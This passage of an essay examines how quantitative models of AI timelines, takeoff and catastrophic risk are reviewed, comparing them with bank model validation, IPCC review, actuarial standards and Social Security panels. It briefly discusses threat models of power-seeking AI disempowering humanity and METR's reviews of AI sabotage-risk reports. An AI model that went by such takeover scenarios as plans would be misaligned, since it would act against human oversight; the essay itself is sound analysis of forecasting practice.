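# Independent review of quantitative models of AI takeoff and risk

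## Takeoff and risk models, and what it means to review one

Quantitative models of AI takeoff and risk use measurements and judgements about AI to estimate when AI will take over the work of AI research, how fast AI will improve from then on (the "takeoff"), and how likely the outcome is to be catastrophic. In an independent review, someone who did not build the model checks its calculations and states which conclusions they can safely support.

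Banks, central banks, climate scientists and actuaries have long had practices for checking models, but AI forecasters have few. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a survey of the field for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that single teams or individuals typically produce the influential models, and that outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, find coding errors or test other assumptions.

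At an AI company, "model" usually means a trained system such as Claude or GPT, but in forecasting, as in banking, it means a calculation.

### Timelines models

A timelines model forecasts when AI will reach a stated level of ability. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) presents one that fits on a single line. All three work at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Their model forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI.

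Three numbers go in. The first is coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers, which Daniel Kokotajlo puts at 2. An uplift of 1 would mean no help at all, so the quantity that grows is uplift minus one, and Kokotajlo has it doubling every 5 months. The last input is the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives, 20. Uplift minus one must therefore climb from 1 to 19:

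months to go = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21

That gives May 2028, counting from August 2026. The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are hard to estimate. For present uplift, Kokotajlo had to weigh a study that found 1.04 to 1.2, which its own researchers thought was biased downward, against a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated about 4.

The AI Futures Project's full model, set out in *AI Futures Model* (2025), also allows for slowing growth in computing power and for AI's help with AI research. It runs many simulations with different parameter values to produce a spread of dates. Its original measure was the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate.

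That measure comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI abilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses more than a hundred software tasks, and skilled professionals are timed on most of them. METR then runs an AI on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the time the humans took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

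An AI's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, though people often misread it as the time the AI can work alone. It also doesn't cleanly separate what an AI can do from what it can't. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Lifland and colleagues objected that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would.

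Forecasts often seem to disagree when they refer to different milestones. The first in the table below comes from the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), and the others come from the AI Futures Project's later work.

| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | An AI does any coding task that a leading company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply |
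| Automated Coder | A company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its coding AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | An AI matches or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work |
| Artificial superintelligence | At virtually all cognitive tasks, an AI's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional |

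In August 2026, the three authors' median dates for the Automated Coder ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected the Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

Such dates matter to officials setting national policy, investors allocating capital and laboratory leaders planning research, the groups Sarma and colleagues have in mind. The November paper moved directly from its date to a call for an industry-wide pause.

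### Takeoff models

A takeoff model estimates how fast AI progresses once AI does much of the research, which is roughly where a timelines model stops. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) builds its case around the returns to research effort, or *r*. Roughly, *r* is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles once.

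Once AI does the research, better software also expands the research workforce, because the same chips can run more or faster copies. If *r* is above 1, this growth more than offsets the rising difficulty of new discoveries, and progress speeds up. At 1 the pace holds steady, and below 1 it slows. Chan and colleagues cite historical estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half.

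The headline figure assumes that "nothing else got in the way", which is a large condition. Computing power for experiments might run short, some tasks might be hard to automate, and a training run can take three months or more however clever the researchers are. The authors give these obstacles as much space as the headline figure, and describe the evidence on several of them as mixed or missing. They still think the possibility is serious enough to urge governments to demand data from AI companies and prepare in advance. Supporting recommendations like these has been the main use of takeoff estimates so far.

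AI research acceleration, which is easy to confuse with uplift, is the factor by which AI progress runs faster than its historical rate, or the part of that factor due to AI. Working from a METR estimate, Lifland and colleagues put the part due to AI at 1.7 for Anthropic, and stress that this is a much larger effect than employees being 1.7 times as productive.

Published forecasts often differ from the model's raw output. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's model, run with Eli Lifland's settings, gave a 43% chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under three years. Lifland raised this to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy. This 17-percentage-point adjustment may well be right, but a reviewer who examined only the code would miss it.

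### Models of the probability of catastrophe

Risk models use the least mathematics. The best-known example is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith breaks the risk into six statements. The first is that by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans and acts strategically, and the last is that humanity's loss of power to such systems amounts to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives each statement a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the six to estimate the overall risk. The result was about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%.

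Such a model turns judgements into a single percentage, which funders can use to compare AI with other dangers. AI companies face a similar question when they write risk reports, in which they argue that the risk from their AI models is acceptable. Their answer may be a word instead of a percentage. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, ends by agreeing with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were "low".

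### Model risk, verification and validation

Any of these numbers can do harm if it is wrong, or if it is right but someone uses it to answer a different question. Bank supervisors call this danger model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US regulators, limits the term to financial consequences. For AI forecasts, the term has to cover any harm from decisions based on a wrong or misused model, such as a government preparing five years too late.

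A model can be misused even if it has no errors. The research group Epoch AI publishes GATE, a model in which investment funds computing power, computing power automates work, and the extra output funds more investment. Epoch AI presents the results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its own forecasts, and recommends using the model more for broad patterns than for specific figures. An official who copied a growth rate from GATE into a budget would create model risk through that use alone.

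The Federal Reserve also wants banks to assess models together, because several may rely on the same assumption and fail at once. This concern is relevant to an August result in which Lifland and colleagues estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive using time horizon, coding uplift and AI company revenue. The three methods gave similar answers, which they found somewhat encouraging. But all three feed into the same larger model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separately built forecasts.

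Model validation means checking whether a model is sound and fit for its purpose, and stating its limits. Engineers divide this work into verification, which is checking whether the code does what the write-up describes, and validation in a narrower sense, which is checking whether the model is the right one for the use. Bankers call both validation.

Epoch AI warns that GATE's numerical solver goes wrong for some settings, and suggests changing the parameters slightly to see whether a surprising result persists, which is a form of verification. GATE also assumes that only computing power and better algorithms improve AI, and verifying the solver can't show whether that assumption is good enough for a given decision. Inputs need verifying too. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its time horizons, which other people's models use as data.

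Structural uncertainty is doubt about a model's form, as opposed to the values of its parameters. Errors in form can be the more serious kind. Between April and December 2025, the AI Futures Project pushed back its median date for full coding automation by three to five years. The group attributed most of the change to better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, and a smaller part to new evidence about AI.

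### What model review is not

Model review most closely resembles journal peer review. Journal referees read a manuscript and advise an editor on whether to publish it, and their involvement ends there. They seldom rerun the code, and they have no say in how a ministry or company later uses the result. A model reviewer starts by considering how the result will be used, and reviews the model again when it or the world changes.

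Public commentary can be excellent. More than 100 people gave feedback on Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, and Sarma and colleagues credit critics of Biological Anchors, an influential 2020 timelines model, with thoughtful work on its central assumptions. But commentators pick the parts that interest them, nobody has to cover the rest, and the modeller can ignore all the comments.

Auditing an AI system is different from reviewing a takeoff or risk model. Auditors test what a trained system can do, or whether its safeguards hold. Their findings may become inputs to a forecast, but an audit of Claude would not test a formula for predicting when the Automated Coder will arrive. The Federal Reserve makes a similar distinction in its model guidance, which focuses on methods that turn data into quantitative estimates and excludes generative AI. The guidance also excludes simple spreadsheet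 arithmetic, so the full AI Futures Model would probably count as a model under its definition, but the three-number version might not.

### The professions that review models

Commercial banks use models to price loans and measure their exposure to losses, and supervisors publish guidance on how banks should control these models. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance replaced a 2011 letter and mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes validating models before first use, monitoring them afterwards, and "effective challenge", which is criticism from objective experts with the standing to get a model changed. The banks do this work themselves. Supervisors do not penalize a bank just for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

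Central banks also forecast the economy to help them set interest rates. Reviewing those forecasts is separate from supervising banks, but the two are easy to confuse because the Federal Reserve both supervises banks and makes forecasts. The Bank of England invited Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting, and he reported in 2024. A review of this kind examines past errors, staff, software and how a rate-setting committee uses the numbers, and it is not backed by a supervisor.

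In climate science, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses published research and runs no models of its own. Its authors circulate drafts to outside experts and governments and must respond to their comments. Separately, modelling groups run the same experiments on their own models, which shows where the models' results differ.

Actuaries calculate how much money insurers and pension funds need today to meet payments that may fall due decades from now. Professional standards require them to justify their assumptions and explain the limits of their results. In many countries the law also requires a named actuary to sign certain valuations, and a professional body can discipline actuaries who do this work badly.

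### Where AI forecasts differ

Few outcomes exist to test AI forecasts against. A bank can test its models against the loans that default every month, but nobody has yet seen an Automated Coder. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, used interim figures and found measurable progress at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, which they later revised to about 75%. This is useful, but the forecasters were grading their own work, and the check covered only early steps. The lack of outcomes is a bigger problem because the forecasts depend so much on judgement. The Federal Reserve recommends checking models that rely on expert opinion against outcomes, and the AI Futures Project describes many of its parameter values as intuitive guesses.

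Private companies hold the best inputs. To estimate *r* properly, Chan and colleagues would need to know how AI companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Giving reviewers access does not fully solve the problem. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR extensive internal evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Banks have a milder version of this problem when they buy a model from a vendor who keeps the code secret. With AI forecasts, anyone can often try the model online, but the data are not public.

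Forecasters also don't have to submit their models for review. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either cover companies' internal use of AI for research poorly or don't specify what to report, and those rules apply to the companies, not to forecasters. Lifland and colleagues rushed out their November forecast because they thought it was urgent, admitted that the modelling might contain errors, and asked readers for corrections. A bank in a hurry may also use an unvalidated model, but under the guidance it should then consider the model's limits, tell the people affected, and decide on controls such as restricting the model's use. For a forecast on a public website, readers have to supply any such controls themselves.

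The first questions in reviewing an AI forecast are who the reviewer is and what authority they have. The next are where the assumptions come from, how much each one affects the result, whether the model's structure and code are sound, and how earlier forecasts compare with outcomes. Probabilities of catastrophe and models built on confidential data need their own methods. The last question is whether review changes decisions. Finance, climate policy and government have a longer record on this than AI forecasting, whose record is short.

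## Who reviews a model, and with what authority

A serious error in a model may go unfixed even after a reviewer finds it. The modeller may disagree, the person who ordered the forecast may be in a hurry, or the reviewer may be too junior to insist. Bank regulators have dealt with this problem most directly, through the idea of effective challenge.

### Effective challenge in US banks

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued their current guidance on models, SR 26-2. Under SR 26-2, effective challenge continues from a model's design through its daily use. The experts who provide it need the skill to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get the model changed.

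A reviewer who lacks any of these can fail. Suppose a junior analyst notices that a loan model assumes house prices never fall. If the head of lending can ignore the analyst, the bank will keep lending on that assumption. An executive whose bonus depends on the loans could get the model changed, but has a reason not to look for its flaws.

The regulators want banks to examine a model more closely the more material it is. Materiality depends on how much business relies on the model's output and what the bank uses that output for. A bank may only need to keep an immaterial model on a list and watch for signs that it is becoming important. The regulators also consider a model's inherent risk, which rises with its complexity, the number of assumptions and the weakness of its data.

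A timelines model would rate high on inherent risk because many of its parameters are guesses. Its materiality depends on the reader, ranging from close to nil for someone curious about AI to very high for a ministry planning its budget around 2028. A bank knows who uses its models, but a forecaster who publishes online mostly doesn't, so nobody is well placed to decide how much review the forecast needs.

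Validation normally comes before first use. If later monitoring shows that a model performs badly, the bank may adjust it, re-estimate its parameters or rebuild it.

The guidance's first limit is that it is not enforceable. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), this change was deliberate, because examiners had long treated the 2011 version as binding. A bank's validators may have lost some leverage as a result, since they could once warn colleagues that an examiner would object and now depend more on their own managers.

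The exclusion of generative AI matters little for AI forecasts, because a timelines model is an ordinary calculation about AI and contains no generative AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

The regulators care more about how rigorous a review is than about which part of the organisation the reviewers belong to. They ask banks to watch for conflicts of interest between the people who develop models and those who validate them, but they do not require a separate department. This suits AI forecasting, a field so small that separate departments hardly exist.

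### The 2011 and British versions

SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). SR 11-7 based effective challenge on "incentives, competence, and influence". It treated independence as a matter of incentives, since a reviewer who gains nothing from approving a model is freer to object to it.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the same guidance in 2017. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* states that independence is "not an end in itself" and that banks should judge it by actions and outcomes. The 2026 preference for rigour over structure was therefore less of a break than it might seem.

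The older text was firmer about authority. Regulators expected banks to give validators explicit power to challenge developers and users and to take their findings to more senior people. They also expected banks to reject any model whose faults were too severe to fix. They suggested judging validators' influence by a record of actual cases in which validation had changed a model or its use. Banks were to review each model at least once a year, whereas the 2026 guidance lets the timing vary.

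They also warned banks not to rely on a model's users for criticism. Users concentrate on the parts that affect their own results, and they rarely question an answer that suits them. The same is probably true of readers of AI forecasts. They have little reason to look for flaws in a forecast of 2027 if they are campaigning for a pause, or in a forecast of 2050 if they think the danger is overblown.

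British supervisors ask for more formal separation between model developers and validators. The Bank of England's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), or SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 and covers banks and similar firms permitted to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. The Bank expects these firms to give validators and developers separate reporting lines, and to let validators take concerns to the board or its committees. A named senior manager is responsible for the firm's whole system for managing model risk. Whoever approves a model should also make sure the firm acts on the validators' recommendations.

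SS1/23 is not law either. The Bank of England stated in *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) that meeting the expectations in SS1/23 is not a condition for permission to use internal models.

The definitions of a model also differ, and this affects which AI forecasts would qualify for review. The 2011 guidance allowed a model's inputs to be entirely expert judgement if its output was a number, so Carlsmith's six multiplied probabilities would arguably have counted. The 2026 definition excludes simple arithmetic, so it might exclude Carlsmith's calculation. The British definition accepts outputs in words, so a calculation that ends in a rating such as "low" could qualify.

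Under SS1/23, firms should also get an independent review of judgement-based changes to a model's output, and should show decision-makers the results with and without those changes. When Eli Lifland raised the AI Futures Project model's figure from 43% to 60%, readers could see both numbers but had no independent review of the change.

### The IPCC's procedure

A bank's validators work privately for one employer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) asks much of the scientific world for comments and later publishes them. Its rules, as the IPCC (2013) amended them, lead to roughly this sequence for a major assessment:

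1. Member governments agree on an outline. The bureau of each working group, a committee that governments elect, then selects the authors and normally two to four review editors for each chapter.
2. The authors write a first draft. Experts normally have eight weeks to comment on it, and at least six.
3. The authors respond to each comment in writing and revise the draft.
4. Governments and experts review the second draft for at least eight weeks, together with the first draft of the Summary for Policymakers. Each government sends one combined set of comments.
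5. The authors respond and revise again, consulting the review editors. Governments then comment in writing on the final draft of the summary.
6. Governments approve the summary line by line. They accept the full report as a whole, without debating each line.
7. The IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' responses on its website.

The review editors help find reviewers, make sure that authors properly consider every substantive comment, and make sure that genuine controversies appear in the text (InterAcademy Partnership, 2025). One review editor normally comes from the bureau and another is an independent expert. Neither may be an author or reviewer of the material they oversee.

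IPCC authors don't have to accept a reviewer's comment, but their reply goes on a record that anyone can later read. Replying takes a lot of work. The fifth assessment drew more than 140,000 comments from about 2,000 experts, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC*.

Governments have the authority to stop an IPCC report, and they have their own interests in its wording. The rules restrict their influence by requiring the summary to stay consistent with the full report, and the lead authors should be consulted on whether it does. A more important limit of this review for forecasting is that IPCC reviewers comment on an assessment of published research and do not check the code of the climate models behind it.

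In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The IPCC was under heavy criticism at the time, partly for a false statement about Himalayan glaciers in its 2007 assessment (PBS, *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat*, 2010). The review did not reassess the IPCC's scientific conclusions.

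The arrangements described in the InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review of the IPCC, could suit a funder of AI forecasts. The IPCC's leadership asked for the review. The UN Environment Programme, one of the IPCC's two parent bodies, paid for much of it under a $950,000 contract, and several governments contributed. The Council's board, not the IPCC's leadership or the UN Environment Programme, chose the 12 committee members after asking academies around the world for nominations. Another 12 experts commented on the draft, and two monitors checked that the committee had considered those comments.

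The Council thought the IPCC's authors were spreading their effort too thinly across comments. It recommended that review editors summarise the most significant issues for authors to answer in detail. Other substantive comments would get short replies, and purely editorial comments would get no written reply. The Council also urged review editors to use their authority fully.

The IPCC (2011) dealt with these points mainly through a revised guidance note for review editors, which it judged sufficient. It also raised the maximum number of review editors per chapter to four because of the workload, and wrote its open search for expert reviewers into the rules. It made no rule on anonymous review and let each working group choose. The panel adopted a conflict-of-interest policy the same year. Its rules now also include a procedure for investigating possible errors in finished reports.

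The 2013 rules appear to remain in force for the seventh assessment, now under way, since the InterAcademy Partnership's 2025 summary still refers scientists to them. The rules provide for two rounds of review, two to four review editors for most chapters, and publication of the comments and responses once the report is final.

### Actuaries and personal responsibility

Actuaries rely less on a separate reviewer and more on the person who signs the work. In Britain, a standard called APS X2 requires members of the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries to consider whether someone should review a piece of work, and whether the reviewer should have had no other part in it. The standard leaves the choice largely to the actuary's judgement, and the reviewer can be a colleague at the same firm.

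Professional discipline gives the system force. The Institute can reprimand, fine, suspend or expel a member. In the United States, the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline investigates complaints and can recommend a penalty to the actuary's professional body, which decides. Losing membership can end a career in work that only a qualified actuary may sign.

Actuaries can be disciplined for poor conduct, but being wrong is not enough. An actuary who chose a reasonable assumption about life expectancy, explained it and followed the professional standards on assumptions has done nothing improper if pensioners then live longer than expected. Signing without checking the data may be improper even if the figure turns out right. Judging conduct separately from accuracy would be useful for AI forecasts, since most of them cannot yet be scored. But AI forecasters have no licence to lose,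 so a careless one risks some damage to their reputation and perhaps the loss of a grant.

### The professions compared

| Field | Who appoints the reviewer | Who pays | Who can block use | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank models | The bank | The bank | The bank's model approvers, on the validators' advice | Usually nothing |
| Central bank forecasts, when outsiders review them | The central bank | Usually the central bank | Nobody outside the central bank | Often the reviewer's report |
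| IPCC assessments | Bureaux choose review editors; experts volunteer | Most reviewers work unpaid | Governments | Drafts, comments and responses |
| Actuarial work | The actuary or the actuary's firm | The firm, or its client through fees | An actuary who refuses to sign; in some cases a regulator | Usually nothing about the review; some disciplinary rulings |
| AI forecasts | Often nobody; sometimes the forecaster, a funder or an AI company | Reviewers themselves, forecasters or donors | Nobody, apart from the forecaster | Whatever the people involved choose |

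In AI forecasting, as in other fields, the organisation under review often appoints and pays the reviewer. AI forecasting is unusual because only the forecaster can block a forecast. A ministry can decide not to use a forecast, but can't stop it from reaching other ministries, investors and the press.

### Who reviews AI forecasts now

Most reviewers of AI forecasts are volunteers who read a draft as a favour or write a critique after publication because the subject interests them. Some earn bounties, such as the cash the AI Futures Project has offered to people who found errors in *AI 2027* or changed its authors' minds. Funders sometimes commission reviews, as Open Philanthropy did for Carlsmith's report. Evaluators such as METR review AI companies' risk reports, which are closely related to forecasts.

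A full review of a takeoff model requires expertise in machine learning and the economics of research, as well as a line-by-line reading of the code. Many reviewers have some of this expertise, but few have all of it. A volunteer can do one part of the review well and leave the rest undone.

A reviewer's independence depends on how the review is arranged. A volunteer needs nobody's approval, but may have defended a rival forecast for years. With a bounty, the forecaster usually decides whether a criticism deserves the money, so bounties work better for plain errors than for disputes about the basic approach. A funder who commissions reviews can choose people who disagree, as Open Philanthropy did. Its reviewers included Daniel Kokotajlo, who has argued that the danger is large, and the philosopher David Thorstad, who is sceptical of such arguments.

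Evaluators get the best access. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts, other internal material, written answers and staff interviews. Evaluators can also let others inspect their work. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) published the original and updated versions of its review, with an appendix describing the process and the changes between the two versions. This is more than banks disclose and closer to the IPCC's practice.

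All these arrangements are weakest in the authority they give reviewers. A bank's validator can take a finding to a manager who has power over the modeller, whereas a critic of a timelines model can publish a blog post. METR can publish its disagreement with a company, which may respond if it cares about its reputation, but METR cannot hold back a risk report or the AI system it concerns. METR's access also depends on the company's continued cooperation.

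### When reviewers are also forecasters

The pool of reviewers is so small that the same names recur. Nikola Jurkovic co-wrote the timelines forecast that accompanied *AI 2027*, and later co-wrote a METR review of an Anthropic risk report. Lifland, the other individual credited on that forecast, had earlier reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, as had Kokotajlo. METR measures the time horizons used in the AI Futures Project's model, so if it reviewed that model, it would be judging the use of its own data.

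A young field arguably can't avoid using reviewers who have published forecasts of their own. Few people have spent months thinking about how AI could speed up AI research, and many of them have published a forecast. Excluding them would leave reviewers who need weeks to learn the subject and may still miss the important mistakes. Older professions also tolerate some overlap between reviewers and the people involved in the work. The FDIC accepts that developers and users may be the best people to do some validation work, provided that an independent person examines it critically. The IPCC lets authors comment as expert reviewers but does not count them as independent experts on chapters they helped prepare.

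Reviewers from the modelers' own field, who read the same papers and attend the same workshops, may share an assumption so thoroughly that none of them thinks to question it. They may also depend on the same few funders, or expect to review each other's work next year. Anyone who has published an early date for automated AI research has a mild stake in other people's models reaching similar conclusions. These problems can arise even when reviewers act in good faith. Harold Shapiro, who chaired the committee that reviewed the IPCC in 2010, noted that the controversy over the IPCC had grown into a debate about "group think" among experts, even though the IPCC draws on thousands of scientists.

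Overlap probably does little harm when a reviewer is looking for coding errors or checking data sources, since anyone else can confirm the result. It does more harm when the reviewer has to judge whether the whole approach makes sense, because an insider is then most likely to accept what an outsider would question, such as whether a trend in time horizons is evidence of when a company could do without its engineers.

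It seems reasonable to require that reviewers be independent of the particular model, as the IPCC does with chapters, and to accept reviewers from within the field. Jurkovic would pass that test, since the METR review concerned Anthropic's report and not the *AI 2027* forecast. But the test is too weak by itself for a forecast that governments might rely on. At least one reviewer should come from outside the field, for example an economist who studies research productivity or a statistician who validates bank models, and all reviewers should disclose their own forecasts and funding. An outsider may take longer and ask some naive questions, but that is much less serious than a government basing its budget on a mistake that forecasters and reviewers share.

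### International and EU bodies

A public body could, in principle, review models with the authority that volunteers lack. Three bodies are obvious candidates, but none is currently responsible for such reviews.

The *International AI Safety Report* comes closest to an IPCC assessment. Governments called for it at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. The report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can manage them. Contributors can discuss a forecast as part of the literature, but they don't rerun its code, and forecasters have no duty to answer them.

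The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and produce an annual report that draws together existing research without telling governments what to do. The panel has more political standing than any group of volunteers, and it could in theory set up a working group on forecasts. But its mandate does not include validating individual models, and its 40 members, who have to cover all of AI, would need a technical staff to do that.

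The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to dealing with forecasts directly. Companies can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to assess severe risks from their most capable AI systems, and in many cases to bring in independent evaluators. They also agree to estimate when they will develop a system that exceeds the highest level of risk they have reached so far, and to explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate.

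That estimate is a small timelines forecast, and the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the rules for these systems, can question it. But the outside evaluators' job is to test the AI system, and the code does not require an independent review of the forecast. The code also binds only the companies that sign it, so it does not cover the AI Futures Project, Epoch AI or other outside forecasters. The AI Office could start by asking companies to get those estimates independently reviewed and to send it the reviewers' comments with the companies' replies.

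## Where the assumptions come from

A reviewer who doubts a number needs to know who chose it and on what evidence. Actuaries have detailed rules for disclosing this. AI forecasters could follow most of these rules without anyone's permission.

### What actuaries have to disclose

American actuaries who build or use models follow the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56*, which took effect in October 2020. Under this standard, an actuary setting an assumption should first consider actual experience, adjusted to fit the case. If that experience is missing or unreliable, the actuary should consider similar experience from elsewhere, and can also use forecasts or market prices. For example, an actuary estimating a pension fund's death rates would start with the fund's own pensioners and then perhaps look at pensioners in general.

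The assumptions should be reasonably consistent with each other, and the actuary should disclose any material inconsistency. An actuary who reuses a model should check whether last year's inputs still fit. The actuary should also judge the assumptions as a set by looking at the output, because ten slightly optimistic assumptions may each look fine and still produce an absurd total.

Actuaries may rely on other people's work if they disclose how far they do so. If they use someone else's model, they should at least try to understand its original purpose, main sensitivities and weaknesses. When relying on an expert, they can consider whether the person's expertise is in the right field, whether other experts disagree, and whether the science is likely to produce useful models at all. The last question would be difficult for anyone relying on a model of AI timelines.

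*Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 41* (2010), an older standard from the Actuarial Standards Board, contains the rules on responsibility. Under it, an actuary's report should name whoever is responsible for each material assumption. If the report names nobody, the actuary who issued it is responsible. When the law prescribes an assumption, the actuary identifies the law. When a client chooses an assumption that the actuary considers clearly unreasonable, the actuary must disclose this and state who chose it and why. An actuary who could not judge the assumption should disclose that too. The Board is revising the standard and took comments on a third draft until June 2026.

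In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) sets the equivalent rules. The current version of its *TAS 100* (2023) has applied since July 2023, and the main principles are mandatory. Actuaries must consider credible alternatives when they make a material judgement. They must also look for bias in their assumptions, including adjustments made "to reflect a desired outcome". If there is too little information to set an assumption reliably, they should consider the range of possible results.

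British actuaries should also tell the user how they derived each material assumption, whether someone else set it, and what has changed since the last exercise. As in the US, they must consider whether the assumptions are appropriate as a set. If a third party imposes an assumption the actuary thinks is wrong, the actuary should indicate any material effect it has on the result.

Both standards leave a lot to professional judgement, so neither guarantees good assumptions. An actuary can thoroughly document a poor guess, but a reader can then see that it is a guess and who made it.

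### Social Security's 75-year assumptions

Every year the trustees of Social Security, the US public pension and disability programme, project its finances 75 years ahead. The programme's chief actuary recommends assumptions, the trustees choose the final ones, and the chief actuary then publishes an opinion on whether those are reasonable. As of 2023, chief actuaries had always judged them reasonable, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Assumptions Used to Evaluate Social Security's Financial Condition* (2023).

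The trustees publish the reasons for their assumptions, so others can dispute them. In 2020 the US fertility rate was 1.64 children per woman, but the trustees' 2023 report assumed that it would return to 2.0 by 2050. They attributed the long decline to women's rising education and employment, later marriage and more divorce, and predicted that these changes would not lower the rate further. A demographer who expects people to marry even later can challenge that prediction.

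The trustees gave similar reasons for other assumptions. They expected the extra deaths from COVID-19 to fade by 2025, and death rates to keep falling in the long run. For undocumented immigration, they had to work with poor data. The rate of new disability claims rose after the 2007–2009 recession and then fell unexpectedly far. The trustees waited several years before lowering their assumed rate in 2019. That change cut the disability fund's projected long-term deficit by nearly half, and a further reduction in 2022 eliminated it. Waiting keeps a forecast from reacting to temporary changes, but here it left the projected deficit much too large for several years.

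The trustees also publish a low-cost and a high-cost projection. Each combines assumptions that push costs in the same direction, except the one for inflation, even though the combination may be unlikely. Treating the high-cost projection as a plausible future ignores whether its assumptions are reasonable together.

AI forecasting has no equivalent to the panels that review the assumptions behind Social Security projections. Since 1999 the Social Security Advisory Board, a separate federal body, has appointed a panel of outside economists, demographers and actuaries every four years. The ten members of the Board's *2019 Technical Panel on Assumptions and Methods* (2019) heard from both the chief actuary's staff and outside scholars, and the Board published the members' disclosures and the slides.

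Panels have usually found the trustees' assumptions reasonable while preferring different ones. The 2015 panel's assumptions would have raised the 75-year deficit from 2.68% to 3.42% of taxable payroll. In the Center for Retirement Research's *Social Security Technical Panel Concludes Trustees Assumption Reasonable*, the panel's chair argued that both sets were reasonable and that no one could yet know which was more accurate. The 2019 panel's economic assumptions would have added 0.9% of payroll to the deficit, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *2019 Technical Panel Shows Social Security Could Be in Worse Shape*.

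The trustees are free to ignore the panels, and the Academy reports only that they "sometimes" change an assumption on a panel's advice. They have clearly adopted some of the panels' advice on how to present and document results. Three panels in a row made recommendations about uncertainty, and the chief actuary's office responded with new methods. The 2007 panel asked for more openness about models and data, and the office put much more documentation online. The 2020 trustees' report took up advice on presentation from the 2019 panel, as PolicyViz's *Visualizing Social Security Data* (2020) noted approvingly.

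Panels had to repeat other advice. Both the 2007 and 2011 panels recommended that the trustees choose high and low values that were equally likely. It is hard to tell whether the panels influenced the assumptions themselves. The 2019 panel assumed less disability than the trustees did, and the trustees lowered their assumption in 2022, but by then they also had new data that supported the change. These examples are not enough to estimate how often the trustees adopt the panels' advice, and a percentage that counted a redesigned chart and a new death rate equally would not mean much.

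The panels also have a limit that matters for AI forecasts. The chief actuary's staff ran every projection in the Social Security Advisory Board's *2011 Technical Panel Report on Assumptions and Methods* (2011). The panel could change the model's inputs, but any mistake inside the model would have affected the panel's figures as well as the trustees'.

### Structured expert elicitation

Social Security's trustees have decades of records on births and deaths. Where records are thin, modellers often have to ask experts, and how they ask affects the answers. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or parameter values from experts. Versions differ, but most go roughly like this:

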